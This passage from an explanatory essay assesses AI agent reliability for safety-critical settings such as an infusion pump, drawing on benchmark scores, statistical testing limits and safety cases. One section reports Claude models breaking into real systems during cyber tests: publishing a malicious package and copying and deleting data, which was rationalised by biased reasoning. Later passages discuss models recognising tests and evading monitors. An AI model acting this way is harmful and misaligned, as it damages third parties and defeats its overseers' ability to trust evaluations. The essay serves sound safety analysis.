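In two runs of a randomly chosen one of these tasks, one would succeed and the other fail a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored 0.60 on GAIA.

The team publishes its results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows six of the models. Its GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark*, and its scores for Google's models come from Princeton's *Provider*. The overall score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability.

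| Model and release date | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: outcome consistency | GAIA: overall | τ-bench: accuracy | τ-bench: outcome consistency | τ-bench: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
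| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Claude 3 Haiku ties for the best consistency score on GAIA because it nearly always fails. The formula works as intended, since it is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy, but readers should not interpret the score on its own.

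Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones. If the pump agent always fails with dialysis patients, the hospital can exclude them from the agent's operating domain, but if it fails with one patient in ten for no visible reason, the hospital cannot tell which patients to exclude. Until the hospital discovers the pattern, however, a consistent failure is also a common-cause failure, because every copy of the agent will mishandle every dialysis patient.

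The full consistency score also covers the steps an agent takes and the time and money it uses. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The team turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings. Low scores quoted from the first version of the paper are out of date. Its formula gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five scored 0, compared with 0.36 under the revised formula.

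Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. For example, GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. However, the overall reliability scores exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of gain, because even a very weak agent scores high. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability score of 0.69, while the top-ranked agent has 74.6% and 0.87. The top-ranked agent therefore closes about 70% of Haiku's gap to a perfect score in accuracy, and about 58% in reliability.

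### Rewording, reformatting and broken tools

The team measured robustness by changing one thing at a time. If $A$ is an agent's normal accuracy and $B$ is its accuracy after the change, its robustness is

$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{B}{A},\; 1\right)$$

The team calculated this ratio for three kinds of change. To test fault robustness, they made the agent's tools sometimes time out or return errors. To test environment robustness, they changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". To test prompt robustness, they had another language model rewrite the instructions the way a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and spelling mistakes but the same meaning.

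Most models scored close to 1 on fault and environment robustness. GPT-5.2 was an exception, as its accuracy on GAIA fell by more than a third when tools failed, but GPT-5.5's accuracy did not fall. Models were less robust to rewording. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.86 on this measure on GAIA, meaning its accuracy fell from 76% to about 66% when the same questions were worded differently.

It seems odd that agents would cope with broken tools and stumble over casual phrasing, but the fault test was fairly gentle. It injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, and the published pseudocode then has the test software itself retry up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the software ran that way, the share of calls that ultimately failed was only

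$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

The faults were also mostly obvious, such as timeouts, error messages and garbled or missing data. None was a wrong but complete and well-formed answer, which is the more dangerous kind of fault for a pump. An agent can easily notice that the monitor has stopped responding, but a weight of 154 for a 70 kg patient is harder to notice because 154 is a plausible weight.

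The ratios also need care because they compare a model only with itself, while a safety engineer would want the failure rate. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model scores 0.98 for robustness, but its accuracy is 20.5%, so it had little room to fall. For a very accurate system, a high ratio can hide a large increase in failures. If a system normally succeeds 99.9% of the time and scores 0.95, its failure rate under the disturbance is about 5.1%, or 51 times its normal rate.

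### Whether agents know when they are wrong

An agent that recognises its own doubtful decisions could hand them to a nurse. To test this, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence (as a fraction) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

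An agent's ability to predict its own success has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Newer models are noticeably better calibrated, although most were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 reached 0.72 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.52.

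For handovers, discrimination matters more than calibration. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every decision is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a nurse choose which decisions to check. With discrimination near 0.5, a nurse who checked the less confident half of the agent's decisions would find only about half of its mistakes.

The agents also gave these ratings after they had finished. That is soon enough to correct a booking, but too late for a pump agent that has already infused the drug. The hospital would need to test the agent's confidence before each rate change, and the scores could be different.

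### Why safety stays out of the average

To measure safety, another language model read the record of each run and looked for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong amounts were the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide severe violations, and their figures illustrate this. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its runs, and its safety score, which also accounts for severity, is 0.962. Including that score in the average would raise its overall result from 0.89 to 0.90, despite the violations. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, yet including its safety score would lower its overall result only from 0.70 to 0.66.

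At least one of GPT-5.5's violations must have been rated high-severity, because their average weight was 0.6 and a medium violation weighs 0.5. Under a hard constraint, a single high-severity violation could block deployment regardless of the model's other scores.

These scores are based on few runs. The published τ-bench percentages fit three runs of each task, or 78 in total, not the five per task that the paper describes. GPT-5.5 would then have broken a rule in 5 of 78 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 14%. Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is wider. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 had one fewer violation (its share of clean runs is 0.949 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), but that difference is no evidence that it is safer. The judge was GPT-4o, an older language model, so it may also have missed violations.

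### Attackers

The study excludes adversarial attacks. This is a large omission for any agent that reads outside text, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. GPT-5.5's perfect score for rewording on τ-bench doesn't show that it can resist such attacks, because every reworded instruction in that test came from a well-meaning customer.

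When a developer does publish a success rate for such attacks, the number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Exposure also depends on what the agent reads. This kind of attacker can't insert text into the input of a pump agent that receives only numbers from a monitor. If the agent also reads referral letters and scanned notes, anyone who can get a document into the patient's file can try to attack it.

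### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. No outsider was attacking the models. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

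Claude Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after trying and failing to abort its task.

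Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. The company initially considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later concluded that this view was too generous. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task, which it calls recklessness.

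Some of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from replaying the incident. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but didn't do so during the task.

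The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it attacked much less often. The research model originally stopped as soon as it recognised that it had reached the real internet, but it continued in most replays.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four. Four in 481 million isn't a useful failure rate, because few of those transcripts would have put a model in a comparable situation, so the company built a simulated version of the test. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The situation is very rare, but the chance of failure in it is high.

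Even the 30% is hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. Any safety evidence is less reliable when models can tell that they are being tested.

These tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Isolating the network properly would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably block such behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion as the model, that nothing was real.

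Anthropic believes that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. That seems right for break-ins, though Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's belief is less reassuring about biased reasoning, because the company had already seen a milder case in a business exercise, where Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. A pump agent with the same tendency might decide that a dangerous blood pressure reading comes from a loose sensor because that lets it continue with its plan. METR, which evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently.

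### Which of these failures would matter in a hospital?

Some failures matter much more than others for the pump agent, based on their severity and exposure. These ratings are judgements, and a different agent would need its own.

| Failure | Severity for the pump agent | Exposure | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated task ends differently | High, if one of the results is a dangerous rate | Every decision | Yes |
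| The same steps occur in a different order | Usually none | Common | Only where order matters, as when a nurse changes the drug |
| Computing costs vary | None, unless a slow run delays treatment | Common | No, if the hospital limits the delay |
| The agent misreads a reworded instruction | High, if the instruction sets the target blood pressure | Every typed order | Yes |
| A tool visibly fails | Moderate, because the pump can hold its rate and call a nurse | Common | Yes, though most agents cope |
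| Confidence doesn't reveal mistakes | High, if nurses check only the doubtful decisions | Every decision | Yes |
| A customer gets the wrong refund | None | None | No, but a wrong dose would be |
| The agent follows hidden instructions | High | Depends on who can add text to the record | Yes, if it reads outside text |
| The agent explains away evidence of danger | Very high | Rare, but an alarm could trigger it | Yes |

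None of these measurements gives a failure rate for a hospital or a power plant. Success on the airline benchmark depends on the final state of the database, so an agent that cancels the wrong flight and then restores it can still pass. An agent controlling a drug pump can't take back a dose it has delivered, and a plant operator who opens the wrong valve may not be able to undo the damage by closing it. Rabanser and colleagues do check for rule violations along the way, but not for physical harm, which can't occur in a database.

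The time demands also differ. An airline task has a five-minute limit, and any success within that limit counts the same, however slow. The pump agent may have two minutes to respond to a fall in blood pressure, and then has to keep working for days, long enough for small errors in its estimate of the patient's condition to build up. A power plant can run for months before anything serious goes wrong, so an agent there would also have to respond well to its first emergency after months of routine operation.

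The scores might also understate how robust a well-designed medical system would be. The Princeton team tested general-purpose models on many kinds of tasks, with one set of supporting software per benchmark. A hospital needs one narrow task done well, and might use a specialised controller instead of a language model. It can also prevent some failures through design. For example, if nurses choose the drug and target pressure from a menu, a casually worded order can't confuse the agent. A menu doesn't help with a believable but wrong blood pressure reading, and neither benchmark tested how agents handle those.

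## How could anyone show that an agent meets the standard?

A hospital could estimate how often the pump agent fails by running it many times and counting the failures. If there are none, the agent might still fail sometimes, but the more runs without a failure, the lower the upper limit on its likely failure rate.

Suppose the agent fails with the same probability $p$ in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean run satisfies

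$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It gives the 1.2% for Utah's 250 prescription renewals. Showing that a failure rate is below $p$ therefore takes about $3/p$ trials with no failures.

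| Rate to show | Failure-free record needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks | Three weeks at one task a minute |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013 | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph for 12.5 years |
| One breach in ten million hours, the pump agent's tolerance | 30 million hours | 1,000 pumps running for 3.4 years |
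| One failure in a billion hours, the aviation limit | 3 billion hours | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 1,000 years |

The driving figures come from Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. Waymo's cars have now covered almost 275 million miles without a driver, but that took years of public service, so the data came too late to help anyone decide whether to release them. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to compare injury rates.

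A clean run is also hard to achieve. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it must fail only about once in 585,000 tasks, a rate nearly 60 times lower than the one being tested. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tasks. A developer who restarts the test after each failure and reports only the clean run will eventually get one with almost any agent.

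### Where testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the need for very long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common bugs appear first, and many rare ones can remain. Littlewood and Strigini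 (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the program needs a long run without failures after each fix.

Using two separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem. Such programs, like language models, tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and both papers argue that measuring how often this happens would take as much testing as before.

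Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The pump agent might qualify. At one decision a minute, 30 million hours contain 1.8 billion decisions. If a simulator could run each in a tenth of a second, a thousand computers would finish in about two days. But the result would apply to simulated patients, who would have only the complications that somebody programmed into the simulator.

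According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore worries that standards won't require quantification because it isn't always possible, and that people who only follow a standard will then miss chances to reduce risk.

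### What prior knowledge adds

The rule of three ignores everything except the test. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a statement of what someone believes before the test, and use the results to update it. Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an observer with no prior knowledge. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of another $t$ hours without one is

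$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run without failure for some time has only a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without one. After a million failure-free hours, an observer could be 95% confident of only another 53,000, which a thousand pumps would accumulate in a little over two days.

Engineers usually know more than that, but their knowledge is hard to turn into a full probability distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". They then consider every prior consistent with that statement and use the least favourable. If $\theta$ is the engineers' confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal $\varepsilon$, the failure-free distance they need to show a rate below $p$ with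 confidence $c$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

For the US road death rate, 90% prior confidence in the hundredfold goal reduces the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. For the pump agent, 90% prior confidence in a rate a hundred times better than the tolerance would reduce the requirement from 30 million hours to about 7.5 million, which a thousand pumps would log in about ten months.

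The reduction in testing depends heavily on the prior. Engineers who began with 95% confidence would need no test at all, so someone has to justify the 90%. A good record on earlier projects isn't enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that after $n$ successes in $n$ projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 92%, but only if the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure that resemblance for software. A better basis, which Zhao and colleagues suggest, is a simple safety system without machine learning that can bring the car to a stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods.

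### Why agents are harder to test

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a hospital records 30,000 decisions by the pump agent, 100 for each of 300 patients, and outcomes for the same patient have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for counting independent votes among language models counts each patient's 100 decisions as about 9 independent trials. The whole record then amounts to roughly 2,750 trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating failure rates from such dependent records as an open problem for language-model agents.

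The agent may also change during the test. OpenAI published its reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 75 days apart, the first on 3 September 2026. At that pace, a test lasting 3.4 years would span about sixteen releases. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. If the old version has driven the required 69 million miles, the new one needs another 19 million when engineers are 99% sure it is no worse, and 170 million when they are 80% sure. The larger figure is more than the new version would need from scratch if engineers could justify 90% confidence in it directly. A hospital can avoid this extra testing by staying on one version, but that version's flaws would remain.

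The same figures apply when a car moves to a new city. A hospital that starts using the pump agent for a new drug, or with sicker patients, likewise can't assume that the agent's old record still holds. Even a trial on the same ward may not match real use. If the agent runs silently while nurses set the rates, it receives realistic readings, but those readings result from the nurses' decisions, so the hospital never sees how the agent copes with the consequences of its own mistakes.

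Some language models also show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it was given, such as how someone will grade it. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model would need it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

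This can undermine a clean test result. If an agent behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of 30,000 trials, the hospital can learn about normal use only from the other 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in 1,000. If the agent recognises every trial, there is no bound. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

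From its work on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) concludes that evaluators might become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because the models may have learned to evade detection. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with ordinary tests before release, and says that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A hospital would have much less reason to worry about this with a small controller that receives only blood pressure readings than with a general-purpose language model.

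### A safety case for the pump agent

No single test can show that an agent meets the standard, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which the UN rules for automated driving already require. A safety case starts with a claim, which the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says must be explicit because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Adler and Klaes describe the rest as an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, evidence for each smaller claim, and the assumptions behind each step.

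The hospital's main claim would be that patients in adult intensive care receive more than the prescribed maximum, or lose their infusion without a nurse knowing, at most once in ten million hours. The case might then look like this:

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump never receives a command above the cap | Every command passes through the limiter | A proof about the limiter's code, and an inspection for other routes to the pump | A service mode bypasses the limiter |
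| The cap is right for the patient | Two separate measurements of weight must agree | Records comparing the bed scale with the typed weight | Staff copy both numbers from the same old record |
| The pump delivers the commanded rate | A flow sensor detects a faulty motor | Bench tests and the failure history of this pump | One calibration mistake affects both the motor and the sensor |
| The infusion never stops without a nurse knowing | A separate device raises an alarm when the flow stops | Drills with flat batteries and a failed network | Staff turn the alarm down at night |
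| The agent reacts to a dangerous fall in blood pressure within two minutes | It does so in trials, and the monitor's own alarm calls a nurse if it doesn't | Simulated patients, silent running and supervised use | The agent dismisses a real fall as a loose sensor, and the alarm uses the same sensor |
| Staff use the agent only in its operating domain | The pump refuses unlisted drugs and won't start without a monitor | A test of each refusal | A patient leaves the unit with the agent still running |

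Writing out the case shows that the original claim covers overdoses and stopped infusions, but not infusion rates that are too low. The fifth row needs its own main claim and tolerance.

It also shows that a hospital can gain more from buying a bed scale than from buying a better model. Suppose staff record a weight in the wrong units once in 10,000 infusions, an infusion lasts 50 hours on average, and each resulting wrong cap leads to an overdose. However good the agent is, that causes one overdose in 500,000 hours, which is twenty times the tolerance. A second weighing that caught 99 of every 100 of these errors would reduce the rate to one in 50 million hours.

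### Moving the limit outside the agent

The first four rows of the table hardly mention the agent. Without the limiter, the hospital would have to show that the agent itself almost never requests too high a dose, which would take 30 million hours without a failure for each version. With the limiter, the evidence about the maximum dose stays valid when the developer replaces the model.

The remaining claim about the agent is much easier to test. If the monitor's alarm reliably brings a nurse in time, the hospital might tolerate one missed fall in blood pressure in 10,000 hours. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes 30,000 hours without a miss, which a unit with 20 pumps would accumulate in about two months. The hospital could repeat the trial for each new version.

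Bensalem and colleagues propose a similar structure for language-model agents in general, with three separately certified layers outside the model. The first checks the plan against the user's instructions and the rules before the agent has observed anything. The second checks whether the current situation is inside the operating domain, and the third monitors the physical action as it happens. The chance that at least one layer fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing. If each fails once in 1,000 times, all three work at least 99.7% of the time, even if their failures are related. To meet the pump's tolerance this way, each layer could fail only about once in 30 million hours.

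There is some evidence that enforcing rules from outside the agent works. Bensalem and colleagues cite Agent-C, which expresses rules about the order of actions in formal logic and forces the agent to follow them. It achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline benchmarks, but that result covers only the rules that people wrote down.

The approach works best when the limit is simple. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot arm that works beside people. A permanent speed limit is easy to verify but makes the arm slow. A limit that applies only when someone is close lets the arm move fast the rest of the time, but the safety function then has to recognise people. They note that common image classifiers get between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong, whereas a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

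### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases on this ground. In 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case at the time, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the key dangers, largely because those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe.

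One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for flaws in the case, which is why the table has a column for doubts. Adler and Klaes also point out that the alternative, a checklist from a standard, depends on an argument too. Nobody writes that argument down, so nobody notices when its assumptions stop being true. Existing standards, for example, assume that safety functions are fairly simple.

Another objection is that nobody knows how much confidence a finished case deserves. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim and should treat their doubt formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the remaining 1% of cases, the argument is wrong and the system might fail every time. The chance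 that it fails on its next use could then be as high as

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0101$$

or about one in 100. Almost all of that comes from the doubt about the argument. Fortunately, a system that fails very often soon gives itself away. With a formula that Zhao and colleagues quote, 1,000 uses without a failure bring the worst case down to about one in 9,600. An argument and a modest test can therefore support much more together than either can alone, as long as the test resembles real use and the agent behaves the same in both.

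When an agent might recognise tests, some researchers prefer not to rely on its good behaviour. In a 2025 sketch of a safety case, Tomek Korbak and colleagues had a red team, a group playing the attacker, make an agent try to leak secret data past the company's safeguards. If the agent fails, the company doesn't need to know the agent's goals. The argument still depends on the red team being as inventive as the agent.

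Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) call for graded certification of agents, like the schemes in aviation and the car industry, in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. They surveyed power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks, and found the same gaps in each, including a lack of standard tests and too little use of formal verification. Grades would help a hospital decide how much evidence to ask for. But Adler and Klaes argue that safety standards never state how much each software measure must reduce failures, which leaves no basis for choosing equally effective measures for machine learning. A grade based on a list of such measures could therefore look more precise than it is.

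### Why people pass with fewer trials

A learner driver passes after less than an hour with an examiner, which by the rule of three shows almost nothing about the risk of a fatal crash. The test may not be very good either. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) found that many testing procedures in US states and other countries generally lack scientific justification, although scores on a hazard-perception test were linked to driving risk.

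Most of our confidence in a new driver who passes a short test comes from what we know about other drivers. Millions of them have passed similar tests, and insurers know how often they crash. The new driver has the same kind of eyes and brain as they do, the same fear of injury, and years of experience of how objects and pedestrians move. The examiner therefore starts with a strong, well-founded prior and only needs to check that this candidate isn't an exception. A new AI model doesn't belong to any such population. Its score on a short test could become meaningful, but only after someone compared the scores of many models with their later accidents.

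Learner drivers also know when they are being tested, and some drive faster once they have their licence. The test can show that they can drive safely, but not that they will, so society also relies on police, insurers and drivers' own wish to stay alive. A test of an AI model has the same limitation, and the model doesn't have a driver's stake in the outcome.

An agent has one advantage over a newly qualified nurse, who has to earn trust individually, because every hour that one copy of the agent runs is evidence about all the others. A hospital could put a new version of the agent on probation, supervising it at first and leaving the most dangerous drugs until last. But a nurse who finishes probation can keep that standing for a whole career, while the agent might have to start again after its next update.

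## Does the answer change when one failure could be catastrophic?

A hospital can put the pump agent on probation because the hospital can recover from the agent's mistakes. A wrong rate may kill a patient, but staff can then stop the pumps, find the cause and protect everyone else. A sufficiently powerful AI system might make a mistake that leaves nobody able to do that. The relevant measure for such a system is the chance that it ever makes such a mistake, which can be high even when the chance per decision is very low.

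### One in a million, a million times

Let $p$ be the chance that an agent fails in a single decision. If its decisions are independent, it gets through $N$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is about 63%. A thousand pumps that each make one decision a minute make a million decisions in less than 17 hours.

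| Chance of failure per decision | 1,000 decisions | 1 million decisions | 1 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, $p$ has to be below about $0.01/N$. By the rule of three, showing this takes about $300N$ trials without a failure, which is 300 times as many decisions as the agent will ever make in use. Testing alone therefore can't justify a deployment in which a single failure is unacceptable.

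Failures are often not independent, and assuming they are can make the risk from repeated decisions look too high. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that an agent has a flaw that makes it fail fatally once in 10,000 decisions, and that without the flaw it never fails fatally. The average failure rate is one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is only about 1%, because failures happen only if the flaw exists. Clustered failures are usually worse for a hospital, but if the first failure is unrecoverable, later ones do no further harm, so clustering lowers the risk for a given average failure rate.

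For safeguards, the same assumption makes the risk look too low. A commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* suggests that if 99.9% of very capable AIs behaved well, controlling the rest would be like building reliable institutions from unreliable people. The comparison holds if the AIs misbehave independently, but copies that share the same motives could all start misbehaving at once.

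The formula also fails if engineers measure $p$ in ordinary conditions, but an attacker, or an agent looking for a way around a rule, then seeks out unusual ones.

### Why a near miss might be fatal

The best-known argument that small errors could be fatal comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book is about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

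Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that many different motives can produce the same behaviour in training. In an answer on their book's website about why training may not produce the intended goals, they give the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might have come to prefer smooth arm movements, or approving looks from its owner, and nobody could tell which by watching it paint. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to reproduce, yet few people were interested when sperm and egg banks gave them the chance to have hundreds of offspring.

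Motives that produce the same behavior in training can lead to different behavior elsewhere. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would have far more options and could invent new ones. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, so whatever the AI's goals leave out may end up at an extreme value too.

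For example, suppose an agent divides ten hours of a nurse's time between treatment and comfort. The hospital wants roughly equal amounts of each, but the agent's score adds up the hours and counts an hour of comfort as 0.9 hours of treatment. The agent then spends all ten hours on treatment, although the weight was off by only 10%.

The result depends on the shape of the score, though. If each extra hour adds less to the score than the one before, as in $\sqrt{t} + 0.9\sqrt{c}$ for $t$ hours of treatment and $c$ of comfort, the agent gives comfort about 4.5 hours instead of the ideal 5. Yudkowsky and Soares say that extreme solutions are common in practice, not that every small error produces one.

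Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a good future for people is a narrow target. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might repeat the same "best" day forever. They use this example, which they don't expect to happen, to show that an AI with nearly the right values might still produce a terrible world. An AI that cared only slightly about "people" might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. They therefore reject the idea that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice and will leave humanity a decent share of the future.

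The last step is that a superintelligence could use its power to overrule people and get what it most prefers, so nobody would be able to correct the error.

Yudkowsky and Soares stop short of demanding perfection. In a footnote, they say people wouldn't have to load every human value into an AI with exactly the right weight, because it would be possible in principle to build one with a deep motive to do what people mean. They consider it even more important that the AI let people correct it, but they expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable. If they are right, almost any error in a superintelligence's motives is a relevant error, so the relevant-error standard is nearly as strict as the every-error standard for this one part of the system.

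### An alien AI that follows instructions

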